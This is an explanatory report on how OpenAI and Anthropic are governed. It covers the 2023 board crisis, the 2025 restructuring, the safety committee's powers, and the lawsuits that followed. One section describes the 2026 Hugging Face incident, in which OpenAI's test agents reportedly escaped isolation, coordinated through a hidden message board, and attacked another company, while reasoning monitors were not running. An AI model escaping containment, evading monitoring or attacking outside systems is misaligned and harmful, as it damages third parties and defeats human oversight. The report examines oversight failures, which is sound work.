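Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit without needing to make money. It ran on donations at first, but the most capable systems needed more computing power than donors would pay for. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors and give employees a stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, and by 2023 it had committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the business.

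OpenAI (2019) described the subsidiary as a "capped-profit" company. Each investor could receive at most a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for first-round investors. TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after the investment had returned $1 billion. If it returned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

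The cap did little to weaken the profit motive, because investors gained from extra profit just as in any other startup until they had made a hundred times their investment. It mainly determined how to share a vast fortune if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most work. OpenAI expected to give later investors lower multiples, and Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

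The rules on control mattered more for safety. The nonprofit's directors controlled the for-profit subsidiary, chose their own successors and owed their duty to the mission of making AGI safe and beneficial to everyone. Investors and employees with a stake signed agreements accepting that this mission came first, even if they lost their money. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the business, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) concludes that no fiduciary duty stopped these directors from harming investors.

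### Five days in November

The board had eight members in March 2019, five of them from outside the company. By November 2023 it had six. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The three outsiders could not outvote the three insiders, so they needed Sutskever's support to remove Altman.

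The four of them dismissed Altman on a video call at noon on Friday 17 November. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board wrote that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The board gave no examples and did not cite safety as a reason. It appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair.

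Brockman was supposed to stay on as president but quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports that three more people had left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft had received only a few minutes' notice of the dismissal. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the company said it remained committed to Murati and her team. But Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors privately pressed the board to bring Altman back.

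Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that "[t]he destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of the law because the directors served a charity, which existed to pursue its mission and not to preserve the business. The same reply would have sounded like an admission of disloyalty if it had come from a director of an ordinary corporation.

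On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. It told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence that Altman had done something wrong.

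On Monday more than nine in ten employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures from 770 employees, while Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 from 700. The employees wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. They also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal.

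The board gave in, and OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes a claim that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was instrumental in Altman's return and in choosing the new board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

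### How far was safety the cause?

During the crisis, Shear wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Many people had assumed that it removed him because he was developing AI recklessly.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the directors. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

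Toner and McCauley gave a different account in an essay for The Economist that May. They wrote that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and of internal safety protocols. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace him.

More evidence came out in spring 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). In recorded testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said that Altman resisted oversight and lied, and that senior managers had brought their own concerns to the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also described growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the business, just as the stakes for AI safety were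 about to rise.

McCauley gave specific examples, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. After Toner published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, Altman allegedly misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. He also did not tell the board before OpenAI launched ChatGPT to the public. Murati supported the general complaint in testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), accusing Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman denied creating a toxic culture of lying.

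Everyone except Altman's strongest defenders now agrees that the directors had stopped trusting him. The dispute is over whether that was a safety problem. Musk's lawyer claimed, for example, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that if this was true, no board should accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Part-time directors get most of their information about a model from management, so they can't judge its safety if they can't believe the chief executive.

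On the other hand, some of the alleged lies were about boardroom politics, and any company's board might dismiss its chief executive for those. There is no public evidence that the directors thought a particular model was too dangerous to release. They probably cared so much about Altman's honesty because of safety, but a disagreement over how to make AI safe does not seem to have triggered the dismissal. None of the evidence is neutral, because the new board commissioned the review and released only a summary, and the former directors were defending the decision that cost them their seats.

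### Why legal control was not enough

No investor had a legal right to stop the board from dismissing Altman or to make it reinstate him. But OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers and the computers they used, and the board could not keep either without cooperation. The researchers could leave at any time. People who resign en masse normally lose their pay, but Microsoft's offer to hire them meant they would lose little.

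Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the company collapsed, the sale would fall through and the shares could become worthless. Fried and Reiter cite research that calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about a social mission. The OpenAI employees had signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, but the agreements did not oblige them to keep working for a board they opposed.

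Microsoft supplied the computing power that ran OpenAI's systems, so any new chief executive would have needed its help. This dependence, along with Microsoft's job offers to OpenAI's employees, undermined the idea that destroying the company might serve the mission. If nearly everyone had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building similar systems with no charity in charge, so the directors could have wiped out OpenAI's investors without making AI any safer.

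Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety, according to the news site Sarkariforms. She left after OpenAI dissolved her team the following year.

The board also handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman respond. It also found that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Toner later said they had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. That doesn't explain why they gave employees so little evidence afterwards. A better-prepared board might have kept the support of more employees, although Microsoft and the share sale would still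 have worked against it.

### The case that guardians are too weak

OpenAI's directors were mission guardians, people who hold power over a company to protect its public purpose and who lack an ordinary investor's stake in it. Toner and McCauley concluded from their experience on the board that companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves when doing so conflicts with profit, and that governments must regulate AI.

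Tallarita also thinks the failed dismissal shows how hard it is for such a structure to resist the profit motive. He adds that even if a board were completely free of investors' influence, somebody would have to make sure it stuck to its mission. A contract could forbid certain transactions or ban stock options for executives, but it could not specify when to dismiss a chief executive or how to balance safety against business in an unforeseen situation. Tallarita admits that this problem may be insoluble, but to address it he wants AI companies to disclose as much as listed companies do, and to give outsiders both the power to enforce the mission and a strong incentive to use it.

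His remedy is better suited to a board that neglects its mission than to OpenAI's 2023 board, which tried to enforce the mission as it understood it. An outsider with a right to sue could not have made researchers stay or persuaded Microsoft to support Murati. More disclosure might have helped, because employees would have known more about the board's complaints before they had to choose a side.

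Campbell's testimony also casts some doubt on the claim that the board was defeated by financial motives. Investors and employees had financial reasons to want Altman back, but an employee who cared only about safety could have signed the letter too. The argument for regulation does not depend on anyone's motives, because a law requiring safety testing would have applied to the same researchers if they had moved to Microsoft.

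### Ben & Jerry's and the case that guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but warn that they may also do too much. Guardians answer to nobody and lose no money if they are wrong, so they can hurt investors and defeat their own mission at the same time. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice-cream maker known for its progressive politics.

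Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it an unusual board, on which independent directors held nine of the eleven seats and chose their own successors. Unilever filled the other two. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the independent directors, for example, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after they objected that the closure would devastate the local economy.

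In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The independent directors had made the decision against Unilever's wishes. Israeli law barred the licensee, Avi Zinger, from refusing to sell in some places under Israeli control while selling in others, so leaving the territories probably meant leaving Israel. Ben & Jerry's chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", which the directors publicly disowned.

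American politicians criticised Unilever, and at least six states ordered their pension funds to sell its shares or bonds. In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to end, now owned the local business outright.

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever, settled and sued again. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

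Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the value of the investors' stakes, Altman got his job back, and the researchers who reportedly cared most about safety, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start competing companies.

| | Ben & Jerry's, 2021 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the guardians controlled | Social mission and brand | The whole company, in law |
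| What they did not control | Operations, finance, the chief executive | Staff willing to leave, Microsoft's computing power |
| What they tried to do | End sales in the occupied territories | Remove the chief executive |
| What happened | The licensee got permanent rights | Altman returned and most of the guardians left |

The damage to Unilever's investors is harder to establish than the failure of the boycott. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results then, and rising commodity prices were to blame, according to the headline of an article they cite. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, later announced his retirement, but the Reuters headline they cite links this to a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. Fried discloses that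 he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) reads the Ben & Jerry's case in the opposite way and blames a parent company that nobody could restrain. The sale to Zinger supports this reading, because the independent directors lost when Unilever used powers they did not share. They also won some concessions in their first settlement. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and later $2 million a year for at least ten years for Palestinian almond farmers, although the two sides went on to dispute both promises.

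It is also unclear whether OpenAI became less safe; Fried and Reiter say only that it may have. Sutskever and Murati left in 2024, but they might have left anyway. Researchers who leave can continue their safety work elsewhere, though their new companies may add to the competition that makes it harder to be cautious.

Both cases fit the argument that guardians are too weak and the argument that they do too much, because the guardians could start a fight but not win it. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. Guardians can reduce that risk by working out beforehand how staff, investors and business partners will respond. If employees can move to a competitor within days, a board may protect the public better by delaying one dangerous model than by dismissing a popular chief executive.

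Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under investor-appointed directors. They may be right, but such directors would also have had less reason to confront Altman if his conduct endangered only the public. They admit that two companies are a small sample and that they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. For companies that want guardians, they recommend letting a large majority of investors remove them, as Anthropic's shareholders can, but acknowledge that guardians who can be removed this way are more likely to do too little.

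## OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring

After Altman's return, OpenAI's nonprofit still legally controlled the business, but in December 2024 the company proposed to end that control by turning the business into an independent public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and run charitable projects in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge. The restructuring OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 removed the caps on investors' profits but gave the nonprofit the final say on safety.

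### What the nonprofit kept

The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what the nonprofit promised California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured largely the same promises before agreeing not to object to the restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

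The Foundation received 26% of the PBC's shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Previously it had owned about 2% of the business and had a claim on all profits above the caps, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics of the restructuring. Outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation gained or lost, because OpenAI has not fully disclosed the old caps or the size of the warrant.

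The stake gives the Foundation a financial reason to want fast growth. In the earlier example, releasing a flawed model three months early was worth $1.5 billion to the company, and the Foundation's 26% share of that is $390 million. The warrant adds to the incentive. The Foundation's $130 billion stake implied that the whole company was worth $500 billion, so the warrant would pay out if the company's value reached roughly $5 trillion and the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the nonprofit's decisions about releasing models.

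The Foundation's control comes from separate Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove directors. Shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes against a removal, about nine in ten of the other shares would have to support it. The Foundation could then appoint a replacement who shares the removed director's views.

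Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board through its Class N shares. But it would then lose the votes that make it hard for investors to remove directors.

The PBC also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell the company or, with narrow exceptions, issue new shares that carry a vote on directors. In the earlier example of a sale, the Foundation could refuse both the reckless buyer's $52 billion and the more careful buyer's $51 billion.

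The nonprofit lost direct control over most other decisions, such as those about lobbying. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built, but it dropped that promise in the restructuring.

### Only the mission counts on safety

The PBC's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. Because the Foundation is a shareholder, its $390 million in the example should not count either. On other matters, the directors balance competing interests, as directors of any public benefit corporation do.

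The rule excludes profit as a motive but doesn't require caution. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that an early release serves it. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future will be safer if power over AI is "broadly distributed" (quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Directors who accept that argument could justify releasing a risky model without mentioning profit.

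The wording of the mission therefore matters. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. But the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI promised to leave unchanged. Jennings's office described that mission as including the safe development of AGI. The shorter statement may therefore not have changed anyone's legal duties, though it gives a safety-minded director less wording to cite.

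The charter does not define "safety and security", so it is also unclear which decisions the rule covers. Suppose engineers find a way to make a model cheaper that also makes its reasoning harder to monitor. If the board treats the change as a safety issue, it can consider only the mission, but if it treats the change as a product decision, it can also count the savings.

### How a release decision reaches the committee

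The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is not allowed to be a director of the PBC, but he can attend that board's meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new model could help an amateur shut down a hospital's computers. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's voluntary safety policy, the finding goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI staff. The group assesses how dangerous the model is and whether its safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, decides whether to release the model and may accept the remaining risk.

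The SSC can review and overrule that decision. The memorandum confirms that the committee can require more safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets all of the company's safety thresholds. It also requires a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published this contract or the 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers.

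Employees take the first two steps, and many of them own shares in the company. The rule that only the mission counts applies to directors, and the memorandum does not mention officers or staff. Altman is both a director and the chief executive. The rule binds him at board meetings, but it is less clear whether it binds him when he approves a release as chief executive. The committee can correct a bad decision at either step, but only if someone tells it enough to recognise the problem.

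### Who can enforce the terms

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, says that "[o]ur primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Lévesque 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). According to the office of Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, the attorney general represents the Foundation's beneficiary, humanity.

| Term | Who can enforce it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints the PBC's directors | The Foundation's board | By using its Class N shares |
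| Only the mission counts on safety | The Foundation; in principle, shareholders; indirectly, the attorneys general | Removing directors or suing |
| SSC can halt a release | The SSC and the Foundation | An order, backed by a contract with the PBC |
| Yearly public report on the mission | The attorneys general | Court action |
| Advance notice of major changes | The attorneys general | Court action |

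The attorneys general's power over the PBC is mostly indirect. Not For Private Gain explains that they could intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. California's memorandum includes a promise that the PBC's charter contains the rule on safety decisions. If the PBC's directors ignored that rule, the state might have to argue that the Foundation had breached its own duty by not removing them.

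The memorandum sets no penalties, but California can take disputes over it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end it alone. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or the loss of the Foundation's power to appoint directors. The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposed change, but it has no veto and would have to ask a court to stop it.

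One of the best-known promises in OpenAI's Charter is probably unenforceable. OpenAI wrote that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The attorneys general made the PBC adopt the Charter as its principles, but Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would have to be in the PBC's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding.

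### How the Foundation has used its powers

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

The delays Kolter mentioned are better evidence than anything from the old structure that the nonprofit can slow a release without causing a crisis. Delaying one model gives employees little reason to resign, whereas most of the staff threatened to leave when the board dismissed the chief executive in 2023. But the public doesn't know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what dangers the committee saw. The committee existed before the restructuring, so one or both delays may have happened under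 the old rules. A short delay is also easy to accept, so the lack of resistance doesn't show what would happen if the committee blocked a model worth billions for several months.

The Foundation's power over the PBC's directors is harder to use, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. To punish that board for ignoring the mission, those nine would have to judge their own conduct. The memorandum requires yearly training on the directors' separate duties, but the PBC's compliance chief helps provide it. One advantage of the overlap is that the directors know the business well, while the outside directors in 2023 complained that they couldn't get reliable information about it.

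Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The memorandum requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies.

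The deal gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, does not sit on the PBC's board. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano. While at OpenAI, he had helped develop a central method for training AI models from human feedback. He later founded a research nonprofit and worked on AI safety for the US government. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he joined the SSC and attends PBC board meetings as a non-voting observer.

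Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put his subjective probability of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down if necessary. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that his appointment was a public relations move, since OpenAI was facing an uproar over safety at the time. Even if that was a motive, the company gave a seat on its most important safety committee to someone who had publicly said the industry was failing to reduce this risk enough.

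Christiano and his colleagues may lack the staff to investigate what the company tells them. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the PBC, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation likewise describes its work as programmes on health, AI resilience and other causes.

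A shortage of staff would be largely the Foundation's fault. The PBC must provide the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The directors could therefore demand a team of engineers for the SSC, although most of the directors would also be responsible for the PBC, which would have to supply the team.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. These organisations could give the committee a second source of information if their findings reach it.

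### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents, which carry out tasks on their own, isolated from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They stole internal credentials and copied private code.

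Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures, outside investigations and press reports. It shows that employees had seen several warning signs.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents began communicating through an improvised message board | A team noticed such messages in May but did not grasp their significance |
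| 27 June | Suspicious activity continued | Responders linked it to a test but advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | The company patched it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| Weekend of 11 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | The company did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | OpenAI had not yet identified its own agents as the attackers |
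| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | It had taken about a week to discover it |

OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring models used inside the company. It later acknowledged that its tools for monitoring the models' reasoning had not run on these tests. One employee admitted that related incidents had been "happening for a while".

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack. If it knew about the crash on 4 July and let testing resume three days later, its members would have to explain why. If nobody told them, the problem was that information did not reach the committee. Kolter's right to information would not have solved this, because he receives what the PBC's directors receive, and a warning that stayed with engineers would not have reached either board.

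The committee's role is also less clear at the stage when the incident happened. Its best-known power is to halt a release, and OpenAI was not about to release the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The memorandum also lets the committee oversee safety during development, and its approval right could cover dangerous tests. But while a release is a natural point to ask for approval, a large developer runs tests all the time, so the committee would need rules on which tests OpenAI should bring to it. OpenAI has not published any such rules.

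It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the rule that directors consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" because the warnings made the attack foreseeable. But the rule governs directors' reasons, and engineers can ignore a warning through haste or poor judgement without any director thinking about profit. To find a breach, a court would need evidence that directors knew of the danger and let financial interests influence their response. The public evidence of this is much weaker than the evidence of careless monitoring.

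OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", paused some of its training and promised better isolation and monitoring. It also said the SSC would oversee its investigation. This lets the committee question management, but the committee is poorly placed to judge its own part in the failure. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

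### California takes OpenAI to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sued both the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew certain models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public by claiming it ran these tests under strict control.

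The lawsuit alleges a public nuisance and a violation of California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. Neither claim requires proof that a director breached a fiduciary duty, which may explain why the state chose them. To win under charity law, the state would probably have to show what the Foundation's directors knew and why they acted as they did. Under consumer protection law, it can focus on what the company did and told the public.

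According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. In the complaint, the office accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The memorandum had already entitled the office to meet senior PBC staff every quarter and to get timely information about OpenAI's operations, but if the allegation is true, those meetings did not make up for the missing documents.

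An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had found. He pointed out that OpenAI had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, warned the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the state's allegations.

If the Foundation were sued, any penalty it paid would come out of the charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect. A court order requiring better monitoring or more independent oversight would avoid that problem and do more to prevent another attack.

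### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose through a private lawsuit. He had donated tens of millions of dollars to the nonprofit before starting a competitor, xAI. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money for its intended purpose. He argued that Altman and others had violated that trust by turning a charity into a business that made investors and executives rich.

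Musk sued as a donor because an ordinary citizen could not have brought this claim. He lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late, in 2024, five years after OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary.

The dismissal did not resolve the main dispute, which was whether Musk's donations had created a trust and whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed it. It therefore does not support OpenAI's claim to have stayed true to its mission, or establish that the 2025 restructuring was a proper use of charitable assets. A successful appeal over the time limit would probably only reopen these questions. California can still pursue its own claims because the memorandum preserves both sides' rights in other litigation.

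Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when an organisation changes gradually. In 2019 OpenAI could still say that investors' profits were capped and that the nonprofit controlled everything. A donor who waited to see whether the 2019 structure would work risked losing the right to sue before the caps disappeared in 2025. The trial still made public much of what outsiders know about the new structure, including Kolter's two delays and several directors' business interests.

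### Verdicts on the first year

The attorneys general praised the deal when it was announced. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said his office had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". Jennings said the terms would put the nonprofit's safety mission first throughout OpenAI. A year later, Bonta blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He has not called the deal a mistake, but his lawsuit is hard to reconcile with his earlier confidence in it.

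OpenAI has consistently presented the Foundation's control as real. The company wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that this control keeps the mission "at the center" and that the Foundation and the PBC share a mission. Both statements accurately describe the legal structure, but they do not show how often the Foundation disagrees with the PBC or what happens when it does.

Not For Private Gain called the restructuring a major loss for the public but a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan. In September 2026, it checked 20 of the deal's terms.

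| Rating | Number of terms |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Not yet due | 2 |

The coalition found no term that OpenAI had clearly broken, but it could only presume compliance with eight of them because the relevant contracts, meetings or decisions were private. The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes more harshly that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That is a fair description of the board, where two of 11 directors are enough to satisfy the deal but cannot outvote the other nine. It is less fair to the SSC, which has apparently delayed models although nobody outside the company forced it to.

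Two terms were not yet due in September. One was Christiano's seat, which OpenAI filled a few days later. The other was the first yearly report on the PBC's progress towards its mission. The restructuring was a year old in late October 2026. OpenAI had published no report by early September, and news coverage since then does not mention one, though one may exist.

The memorandum specifies little about the report's content beyond progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply by listing grants and popular products. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to explain what counts as a safety decision, when the SSC has delayed a model, how many staff the committee has and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing anything useful to hackers or competitors.

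### Preparing to sell shares to the public

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026. Altman told Fortune in September that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By early December, OpenAI planned to list in 2027 but had not set a date, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV (2026, *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat*).

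Financial pressure on OpenAI is already growing. NTV, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below its internal target. It had also raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking from investors. In a memo that week, its president, Greg Brockman, told employees that going public would bring closer scrutiny of business results. He also told them to aim for most projects to pay off within about six months, so a three-month safety delay would use up half of that time.

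A stock market listing alone would not end the Foundation's control. Investors could not take away its Class N powers without its consent, and the Foundation would have to notify both attorneys general before giving up its right to appoint directors. The greater danger is that the Foundation gradually stops using those powers because its directors worry about the share price. They are not allowed to consider the share price in safety decisions, but outsiders would rarely be able to tell if they did.

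Bracy's coalition of more than 50 organisations wants the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales, to delay or restrict the listing until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its structure. Investors also have reason to want this information, because the SSC could halt a product they were counting on for revenue. OpenAI would probably have to describe the committee's approval right in its prospectus, and might have to publish the underlying contract.

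## Anthropic's benefit trust and its 2026 share listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public before OpenAI did. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, is meant to protect its mission and chooses some of its directors. For the listing in November 2026, Anthropic gave its founders a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters. Outside investors therefore can't vote to put profit ahead of safety, but it is much less certain that the trustees could stop the founders from doing so.

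### The design of the trust

An early version of the trust appeared in the contracts for a 2021 funding round. In 2023 Anthropic wrote the trust into its charter by creating Class T stock, which only the trust can hold. The stock lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors but gives it no share of the profits.

Anthropic explained at the time that being a public benefit corporation let its directors weigh harm to the public but gave them no incentive to do so. The trust was meant to create that incentive by having people responsible for the mission choose some of the directors. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust's designers present this as Anthropic's main innovation.

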